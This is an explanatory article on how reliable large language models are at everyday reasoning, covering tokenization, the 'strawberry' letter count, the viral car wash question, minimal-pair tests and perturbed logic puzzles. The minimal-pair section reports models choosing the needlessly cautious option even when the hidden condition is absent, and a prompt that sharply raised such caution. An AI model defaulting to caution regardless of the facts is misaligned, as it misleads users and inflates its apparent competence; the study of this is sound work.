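# How reliable large language models are at reasoning and moral judgement, and why they are called stupid

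## What language models are and why people call them stupid

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on LLMs. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several computer programs had checked it. In the same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published a set of questions in *Humanity's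 First Exam* that most people answer in about a minute, and leading models still got some of them wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

People who see failures like that tend to call the models stupid. They use the word for several different complaints, and knowing how a model turns a question into an answer helps in judging which are fair.

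### How a model produces an answer

The network receives a user's text as numbers rather than letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says this list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. An algorithm builds the list by frequency, so a common word has its own token, while a rare surname is split into several.

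The network uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token on the list is to come next. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's example, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of others. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end.

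The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network. At each position the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that token. A probability of 8% gives a penalty of about 2.5, 50% gives about 0.7, and 100% gives zero. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the penalty smaller. Nothing in this procedure labels a sentence as true or false. Facts get into the model because they help to predict text, and the finished model has no table in which to look them up.

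After pretraining, a network continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it again on examples of instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, on roughly 13,000 examples written by people. Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. This rewards answers that people like, which are often but not always accurate.

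A model can also do only a limited amount of computation per token, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers. Early models often answered maths problems in one or two tokens and got them wrong. Researchers then found that if the prompt contained worked examples (Roger has 5 balls, he buys 2 more, 5 + 2 = 7), models wrote out steps of their own and did much better. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can use the text as scratch paper. A reasoning model is one trained to write such steps without prompting, mostly by giving it maths and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarding the runs that end correctly.

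The same question can get different answers on different runs because most products choose each token by a weighted random draw. If the software always took the most probable token, the same input would in principle always give the same output, but the text would be dull and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Two candidates at 80% and 20% stay as they are at a temperature of 1, become 94% and 6% at 0.5, and become 67% and 33% at 2. Because every token affects the choice of the next, one early draw can change the rest of an answer. Two people can therefore put the same question to the same model and get opposite replies, and neither can tell from a single reply which is typical.

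### The letters in "strawberry"

For a while, people commonly embarrassed chatbots by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Most models answered 2 instead of 3, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for chunks of text. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the word was split into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the network received three numbers and no letters. A model can't look along the word as a person does, so it can count the letters only if it has learned from other text the spelling that goes with each number.

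The models had mostly learned how "strawberry" is spelled. When a user asked first for a list of its letters and then for the number of r's in that list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 3. Their difficulty was in going from the spelling to a count in one step. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model code-named Strawberry, answered correctly without being asked to list the letters first, but took about 22 seconds.

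*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested the token explanation on a much larger scale. It asked seven models about the letters in 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, drawn from ordinary text. When asked how often a given letter occurs, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time and the seven models averaged 77%. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether the count was right (−0.05 on average). Accuracy was lower for longer words (−0.21) and for words in which the letter occurs more often (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models were asked where in a word a letter first appears. They did worse when the token containing the letter was longer (−0.23). None of these correlations is strong, but they indicate that the popular explanation is only partly right. Tokens do remove the letters from the input, but for counting, how a word is split seems to matter less than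 how long it is and how many times the letter occurs.

This was an error of earlier models. Barolo, writing in early 2026, already places it in the recent past, and a screenshot from 2024 is evidence only about the models of that time.

### What people mean by "stupid"

The strawberry question became famous because language models got it wrong even though it is easy for people. The simplest complaint about the models is that they fail at easy tasks, and it depends on comparing them with people. People don't call a pocket calculator stupid for being unable to count letters, because they don't expect it to do what a person can.

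A separate complaint is that the failures are unpredictable. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the model does badly at a task, and anyone who tests it can see that. In the second, the results look adequate until someone changes a detail of the wording. Users could learn to work around a model that always gave the wrong answer of 2 to the strawberry question, but not one that was right on some days and wrong on others.

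Confident wording makes both problems worse. Models produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, in the same fluent prose as true ones. Without a warning, the reader may never spend the few minutes needed to check a wrong answer.

The vaguest complaint is that models lack judgement, and it may matter most to people who ask a chatbot for advice. A model could have this fault without any of the others on this list. It includes missing the point of a request, giving weight to the wrong things, and reaching moral verdicts that depend on how someone tells the story. Song and colleagues cite studies in which models contradicted their own ethical judgements when a question was slightly reworded or asked in another language.

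The best-known insult, "stochastic parrots", fits none of the four exactly. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and they argued that a language model strings words together according to how words combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. This is a claim about what happens inside the model, and a long run of correct answers does not by itself refute it, since a parrot may recite perfectly. "Stochastic" is literally true of software that draws its next token at random from a weighted list, and the dispute is over "parrots". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of part of the paper, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and Mitchell each wrote an update in 2026. By then the phrase was also used as a joke at the critics'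 expense. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in the headline of his post on the Riemann proof, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note about the irony when readers thought he was belittling the models.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was telling interviewers in 2024 that the models of the day were less intelligent than a house cat. A cat has a working grasp of the physical world, remembers things, and can plan a route to the top of a cupboard. He thought the models lacked these abilities and that no amount of fluent text would make up for that.

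Nouha Dziri, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, said in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* in January 2025 that models did amazingly well on certain tasks, but that on others "they're shockingly stupid". In early 2023 her team asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and at first it was right 59% of the time. With four-digit numbers, that fell to 4%. The team also gave it logic puzzles that involve using clues about a row of houses to work out who lives where and who owns the zebra. GPT-4 always solved the version with two houses and two attributes per house, solved 10% of those with four of each, and never solved the original, which has five of each.

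To test whether GPT-4 had simply seen too few multiplication problems, the team trained an older model, GPT-3, on 1.8 million of them. It then did very well on new problems with the same numbers of digits, but it got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination missing from its training examples. Dziri's point was that anyone who has grasped multiplication has a procedure that works for numbers of any length. This seems a fair verdict on those two models, but neither was a reasoning model, and the GPT-4 results were nearly two years old when the article appeared.

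### Capability, reliability and the jagged frontier

Researchers call the pattern that Dziri described the jagged frontier. The frontier is the boundary of a model's abilities, and it is jagged because it includes some very hard tasks and excludes some easy ones. Kelly and colleagues credit the phrase to work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. Such unevenness would be very odd in a person. Human abilities go together, so an employer who hires a number theorist does not test whether the candidate can count mugs, and most human exams rely on the same kind of inference. With an LLM the inference is unsafe in both directions, because how well a model does at either counting or proofs is little evidence of how well it does at the other.

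The word "stupid" blurs the difference between capability and reliability. Capability is what a model can do on at least some attempts, and reliability is how consistently it is right across repeated attempts and equivalent wordings. The two can differ greatly even on a single question. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.1⁴) of being right at least once in four attempts, but only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being right all four times.

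Which figure matters depends on the job. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away any number of bad attempts and keep the good one. Someone who uses a model to enter invoices needs every entry to be right, and usually has no program to check them. This partly explains how the same kind of system can produce a great proof and miscount a row of mugs.

Repeated attempts help only up to a point, because runs are often not independent. A model gets some questions wrong on every attempt, and more tries don't help with those. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and found that, on average across models, roughly half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest came from questions that the same model sometimes got right.

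All of this assumes that someone can mark the answers. A grader can check that 17 × 24 is 408 without making a value judgement. But whether a woman should report her brother for tax fraud is a value-laden question, one whose answer depends on moral or other value judgements, and it has no agreed answer key. Researchers therefore test whether a model's verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. They apply a perturbation, a controlled change such as telling the same story from the brother's side, and report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes.

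Experimenters running such a test also have to rerun the unchanged question to count how many verdicts flip by chance. They have to decide whether the change really was irrelevant, which can itself be a moral judgement. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model judges well, since a model that answered "no" to everything would never flip. Still, if a model gives different verdicts on the same facts, at least one verdict rests on something other than the facts.

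The evidence on these complaints includes viral examples, controlled experiments, benchmarks that repeat each question, records of real use, theory, philosophical argument and expert opinion.

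## The car wash question, from viral post to paired experiments

On 15 February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question he had asked four chatbots. He wanted to wash his car, and the car wash was 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

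Answering the question takes no special knowledge and, unlike the strawberry question, doesn't depend on how models receive text. Within months, several groups of researchers had tested it and similar questions.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Four days after the post, the company Opper published the results of its test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Opper sells access to other companies' models, as well as tools for adding context to prompts. The article ends by recommending such context, so the company gains if readers conclude that models are unreliable without help. Opper also published the data from every run.

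Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three were wrong all ten times, and the other 15 were sometimes right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

For some models, the repeats reversed the first result, so a single try could rank two models in the wrong order. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose "drive" on the single try, but argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. On the ten reruns it made the same argument and chose "walk" every time. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

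Ten tries are still not many. A model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten right, and one that is right 20% of the time has the same chance of getting all ten wrong, which is what "never right" means in this test.

Opper also had the firm Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well. The survey contradicts the opening claim of Wunderlich's article that any human instinctively knows the answer, though some people probably tapped a button without thinking. The human figure is the share of people who were right once, whereas a model's score is how often the same model was right in ten runs. The survey therefore gives no evidence that individual people answer the question inconsistently.

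### What a viral example can show

A screenshot of a wrong answer proves only that a model gave that answer once. Screenshots can't show how often models answer wrongly, because people rarely post the questions that chatbots get right, and the failures that spread are the ones that look worst. Opper's test reduced this selection bias by including many models and repeating the question. But Opper picked the question because four chatbots had already got it wrong, so a model's score on it doesn't estimate how often the model fails at everyday questions in general.

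Viral questions also tend to be short, so they leave things out. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* quotes a defender of the models who called the example "stupid and unclear". The question does not say where the car is. In Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would make sense only if the car were already there. The ambiguity is real but small, because someone whose car is already at the car wash has nothing to drive there and so no reason to ask.

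Retellings can change the question substantially. Opper's *The car wash is 5 minutes away, on foot*, a poll of four models, asked whether to walk or take the car and never mentioned washing anything. Three models chose the car. GPT-5.4 chose to walk and added that the car would be needed if the point was to wash it, which is arguably the better answer. *The Carwash Test*, by the blogger chorrocks, used another version, in which the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away, and counted roughly half of nine systems as failing. Because these questions differ, a score on one does not carry over to another.

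The IBM scientist Chris Hay argued in the same IBM article that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" (the writing of intermediate steps) switched off. Opper's results support him only in part. One version of Grok was right eight times out of ten with reasoning on and never with it off. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, was right every time. Repeating a single question cannot establish why models fail. Researchers have to change parts of the question and see which changes alter the answer.

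### Moving the car wash further away

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did this in three experiments. They began by varying the distance. For this they used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers inside the network, so that anyone can run the model and read its probabilities directly. Li and colleagues gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" as the start of an answer, and compared the probability that the next word would be WALK with the probability that it would be DRIVE. Their score is

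s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A score of zero means the two words are equally likely. A score of +2.2 means WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE, and −2.4 means DRIVE is about eleven times as likely as WALK.

Li and colleagues asked seven models about a car wash 100 metres away, using six wordings. Six of the models favoured walking in every wording, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. They also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. The tyre question is a poor one, since many people would rather not drive on a flat. Across the three questions, the six models favoured driving in only 9 of 108 cases. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in 16 of its 18 cases, including all six about the car wash.

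Li and colleagues then moved the car wash through 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison they did the same with a coffee shop, to which it makes sense to walk if it is near and drive if it is far. Suppose a model treats the need for the car as decisive. Distance should then make no difference to the car wash answer, and the score should stay below zero throughout. Suppose instead that the model treats the need for the car as one consideration among several. The car wash scores should then follow the coffee shop scores, but lower by some fixed amount δ:

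s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ, where d is the distance.

All seven models fitted the second description better. Their car wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee shop scores did, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, but were lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. At 10 metres it scored +6.1 for the coffee shop and +2.4 for the car wash. It first favoured driving to the coffee shop at 3 kilometres and to the car wash at 1 kilometre. It still favoured walking to a car wash 800 metres away, although the car has to be there whatever the distance.

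GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly, but it reached its answer in much the same way as the models that failed. Its car wash score also fell as the distance grew. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with (+0.9 for coffee 10 metres away), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving in every car wash answer. But in Opper's test, which used a distance of 50 metres and a different answer format, the same model was right once in ten tries.

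The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two sets of scores that fall with distance will correlate. The shift is also not very constant. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two scores was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. It is more telling that no model's car wash scores stayed flat as the distance changed. Even this result applies only to immediate answers, because Li and colleagues read the probabilities before the models could write out any steps.

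A model can also choose correctly while treating a condition as one consideration among several, if it gives the condition enough weight. Li and colleagues tested six of the models on a similar scenario, in which a cheap shop does not offer the service the user needs, and varied the price from nothing to $500. Five of the six favoured the right choice at every price, though their scores changed with the price.

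### Five hundred everyday questions

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices. In 142 of them, some tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, points to one answer, and an unstated condition rules it out. They sorted the conditions into five types:

- presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
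- capability: the proposed means cannot do the job, like carrying a sofa home on foot
- validity: something the plan depends on is not the case, like driving on a flat tyre
- scope: the place does not offer the service, like tyre repair at a petrol station
- procedure: a step or time window is missed, like going to a shop after it has closed

Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. Two people regraded a sample of 300 and agreed with it about 90% of the time.

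The models averaged 84.2% correct on the 142 questions with a hidden condition. They averaged 61.5% on presence questions, against 81.7% to 93.3% on the other types, and presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got about 60% of the presence questions right, Meta's Llama 4 Scout 29%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%. So the viral post had found a real but fairly specific weakness. Most models usually account for a closed shop or a heavy sofa, but they often fail to account for an object that has to come along on the trip.

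The 500 prompts also included 19 scenarios, each in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak misleading feature. In the car wash scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door in the strong version and about two miles away in the weak one. Average accuracy was 70% on the strong versions, 76% on the medium and 84% on the weak. This fits the distance experiment, and in this test the models could write what they liked before answering.

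Another 141 prompts were rewrites in which the hidden condition no longer applied. In the car wash example, the user wants to pick up a gift card at the counter, so walking is fine. Although the tempting answer was now correct, 11 of the 14 models did worse on these prompts, and the average fell to 73.9%.

### Right answers from a habit of caution

That drop suggests that some models had been getting the original questions right for a bad reason. One model might answer "drive" because it recognises that the car must be at the car wash. Another might favour driving whenever a question involves a car, or favour whichever option seems less likely to go wrong. Both pass the viral test, and they differ only on the gift card question, where the first switches to "walk" and the second still answers "drive". If every question in a benchmark has a hidden condition, the second model's habit raises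 its score.

The 141 rewrites could not settle the matter because they changed too many details at once. The gift card version, for instance, also drops a road trip and adds a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues therefore built a third test from minimal pairs, which are pairs of questions that differ in one small fact that reverses the right answer. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which changes the better choice because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not. The two questions in a pair differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

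Li and colleagues wrote 141 candidate scenarios with help from Claude and had five of 22 trained annotators judge each version. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better choice in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed between versions. One hundred scenarios passed.

The car wash scenario was not one of them, because it failed even after a rewrite. The published list of exclusions gives no further reason, but disagreement among the raters would not be surprising. If 71.5% of people choose "drive", as in Opper's survey, a random panel of five has only a 56% chance of including at least four who do. That makes the scenario a borderline case by Li and colleagues' standard for a clear question.

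Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. Call the option that respects the hidden condition, such as driving, the cautious choice. Li and colleagues define two quantities:

- pA is how often a model makes the cautious choice when the condition applies, which is correct.
- pR is how often it makes the cautious choice when the condition has been removed, which is a mistake.

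Selectivity, S, is pA − pR. A model that always answers correctly has an S of 1. A model that always makes the cautious choice has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its S is 0, the same as for a model that flips a coin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, which equals (1 + S)/2.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time the condition applied and 18% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805. An ordinary benchmark would report only 1.00 and 0.92, which would overstate both models' performance, GPT-5.4's by more. The table gives selected results from Li and colleagues, who calculated the last two columns from unrounded figures, and adds an imaginary model that is always cautious.

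| | pA | pR | Selectivity S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a condition that applied. The ranking also changed when both versions of each question counted, instead of only the version with a hidden condition. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

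DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, but its lead of 0.009 is much smaller than the uncertainty in its own score (the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92), so it is fairer to call the result a tie. A new group of people would probably score a little lower than these raters, because Li and colleagues calculated the human score from the same ratings they had used to pick scenarios on which people agreed.

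It is debatable how serious the unneeded caution is. Selectivity counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in life their consequences often differ. Someone who hires a van for a lamp wastes some money, while someone who walks to the car wash without the car achieves nothing. Caution may even be sensible when a question is unclear, but these questions were clear enough for people, who made the cautious choice needlessly only 10% of the time. The raters also found the versions without the condition somewhat less natural to read, and the odd wording may have led some models to answer as if there were a catch.

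Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the prompts correctly all seven times, and counting prompts it got right at least five times out of seven did not raise that figure. Nearly all of its errors came in scenarios where it consistently made the cautious choice in both versions, so asking it again would not have helped.

The original weakness also appeared in the pairs. When the condition applied, the ten models together were right 73% of the time on presence scenarios and at least 92% of the time on every other type. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive an average of only 46% of the time. There were just 16 presence scenarios, and results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time.

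### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a model has learned that a car wash needs a car, a better prompt might get it to use that fact. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when standalone chatbots answered "walk", and wanted to know which part of the program's instructions was responsible.

In the first study, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, with the distance set at 100 metres, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The model was never right with no instructions or when told only to act as an expert adviser. Jo then added STAR, a scheme for preparing interview answers, which made the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. With STAR, it was right 17 times out of 20. When Jo instead added facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway,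 it was right only 6 times. It was right 19 times with both the scheme and the facts, and all 20 times when Jo also added some further background.

The written answers suggest why the scheme helped. All 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Once the model had written that the car must get there, "drive" was the natural continuation. Jo concluded that structure matters more than extra information. The gap between 17 and 6 supports this for the one question and model Jo tested. The last step, from 19 to 20, is a difference of only one answer.

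Two weeks later Jo published a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which corrected some of the claims in the first study. With the short STAR instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then placed the same scheme inside InterviewMate's real instructions, which were more than 60 lines long. There the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

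Jo blamed lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be driven to the car wash, and finally recommended driving. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only those lines. The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR rather than the newer model.

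Neither study included a question to which "walk" was the right answer, so a prompt that made Claude always recommend driving would have scored 100% in both.

A larger study has a similar gap. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but are full of numbers, so they look like arithmetic problems. In one, the user has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand using an open funnel, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. A good answer points out that the sand would run straight through the funnel. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the requests and kept ones that strong models got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

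Their most useful finding is that models often noticed the problem but carried on. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and declined in 27% of its answers, and in another 44% it recognised the problem but did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues took answers of this second kind from four models and asked each model about the fact without the surrounding story. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, so the models had the knowledge but had failed to act on it.

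Short instructions helped considerably. When Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the tools and conditions could do the job, GLM-5.1 avoided the trap 57% of the time instead of 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43% instead of 13%. Two other instructions raised the scores by 18 to 22 points. But every request in the test was impossible, so the study cannot show whether the same instructions would also make models object to good plans.

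DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than nine of the 12 models in this study, even though it had the best score on the minimal pairs. Choosing between two options in a short question seems to be a separate skill from challenging the premise of a long request.

Li and colleagues ran the missing check on prompts that closely resemble these. They tested 12 combinations of four models and three instructions, which were to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Using an analysis they had fixed in advance, and after correcting for the number of tests, they found a clear improvement in only one combination, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Selectivity fell in six of the 12.

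A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 was then right about as often as before when the condition applied, so a test without pairs would have shown no harm from the instruction. But the model was needlessly cautious 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. Listing the conditions raised its score on the 500 prompts from 65.8% to 74.8%, counting only prompts that it got right all ten times, but the same instruction lowered its selectivity on the minimal pairs by 0.04. Greater caution alone would not explain these results, because on the 500 prompts GPT-5.4 improved both where the condition applied and where it did not. The two tests differ in wording, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues do not claim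 to know which difference matters. GPT-5.4 did have room to improve on the pairs. All of its misses were in presence scenarios, and none of the instructions made it noticeably better at them.

Li and colleagues did not test the exact prompts used by Jo or by Wu and colleagues, so these results do not refute those studies. But they do mean that a higher score on questions with a hidden condition does not by itself show that a prompt has improved a model's reasoning.

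Grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers and gave it the same notes on the hidden condition for both versions of each question. In the versions where the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the response being graded, it graded 480 answers without a mistake.

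### How later models answer

Opper ran several small polls titled *I want to wash my car*, each of which asked a few newer models the original question once. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 answered "drive" and Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk". Later that month, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered "drive". Opper asked the same four again in June, and GPT-5.5 recommended walking, to save fuel. In July, Grok 4.3 recommended walking in another poll with slightly different wording. Single answers cannot establish an error rate, but these show that two models that were right in May could still be wrong weeks later.

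The newest of these answers date from 30 July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both chose "drive" in an Opper poll, so they don't show how models released since that autumn respond. Claude Fable 5 also called the question "a classic trick question", which suggests that its training text may have included this example or others like it. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, had already said that people could no longer use the car wash question to catch models out, because it was on Reddit and "it's been learned". But some models still answered it wrongly in June and July.

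A model can also answer correctly without having seen the post. Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test, which was published four days after Kévin's post. The model had already been released, so it was too soon for it to have learned from the post.

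## Experiments that alter logic and maths problems

Unlike the car wash question, most well-known logic and maths problems have been online for years, so a model that solves one may have memorised the answer. Researchers therefore test models with perturbations that keep a problem's logic but change its names, numbers or wording. A person who can work out how many eggs are in 3 boxes of 12 can also do it for 4 boxes of 6. If a model is much better at one than the other, it is probably relying on something besides arithmetic.

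Researchers also make problems bigger, for example by adding pieces to a puzzle. These results are harder to interpret, because a longer problem gives more chances to make a mistake, and people also make more mistakes in long sums.

### Alice and her brothers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a family puzzle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters. The tempting wrong answer is six, which leaves Alice out.

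The four versions of the problem differed only in their two numbers, both seven or lower. Each model answered each version at least 30 times with every style of prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. It made 60 attempts at each, so the standard error of each score is at most about 6.5 percentage points, and luck cannot explain the gap. The gap remained when the prompt included an instruction to think carefully.

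Across the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and some were never right. GPT-4's average is misleading because it suggests the model was right about half the time on each version.

A model might fail at this puzzle because it misreads family relations or adds badly. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three questions, and the large differences in score between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original. The models could count Alice as one of the girls but did not reliably count her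 as one of her brother's sisters.

Asking a model several times and taking its most common answer would not have helped, because on the low-scoring versions that answer was wrong. It often came with a confident and plausible explanation.

Nezhurina and colleagues released the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and solved it nearly every time, but did badly on a close variant, not yet public, that mentions Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had got into the model's training data. To test whether that could explain the results, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the variant. So a model can learn to solve a puzzle from training examples and still fail on a close variant. It is less clear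 that this happened to Claude, because a month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer variants of the puzzle, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 59% on the friends puzzle. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the new variants, and their scores varied little between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues note that these two may have been trained on similar puzzles. That is possible, but the same doubt applies to any success by a model whose training data are secret, so it isn't evidence that these two have a hidden weakness.

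The claim in *Alice in Wonderland* has become more moderate since the first version in 2024, which had "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title. The 2026 version describes "generalization deficits" and reports that large models such as GPT-4 sometimes reason through the puzzle correctly from start to finish. It also acknowledges that its puzzles are not very diverse. The reasoning models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the January 2026 publication date makes the results look more current than they are.

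### Changed numbers, extra clauses and reversed facts

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had used templates on a larger scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school maths problems, and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these than on the originals. Nezhurina and colleagues consider this weak evidence of a breakdown, since GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the altered problems well.

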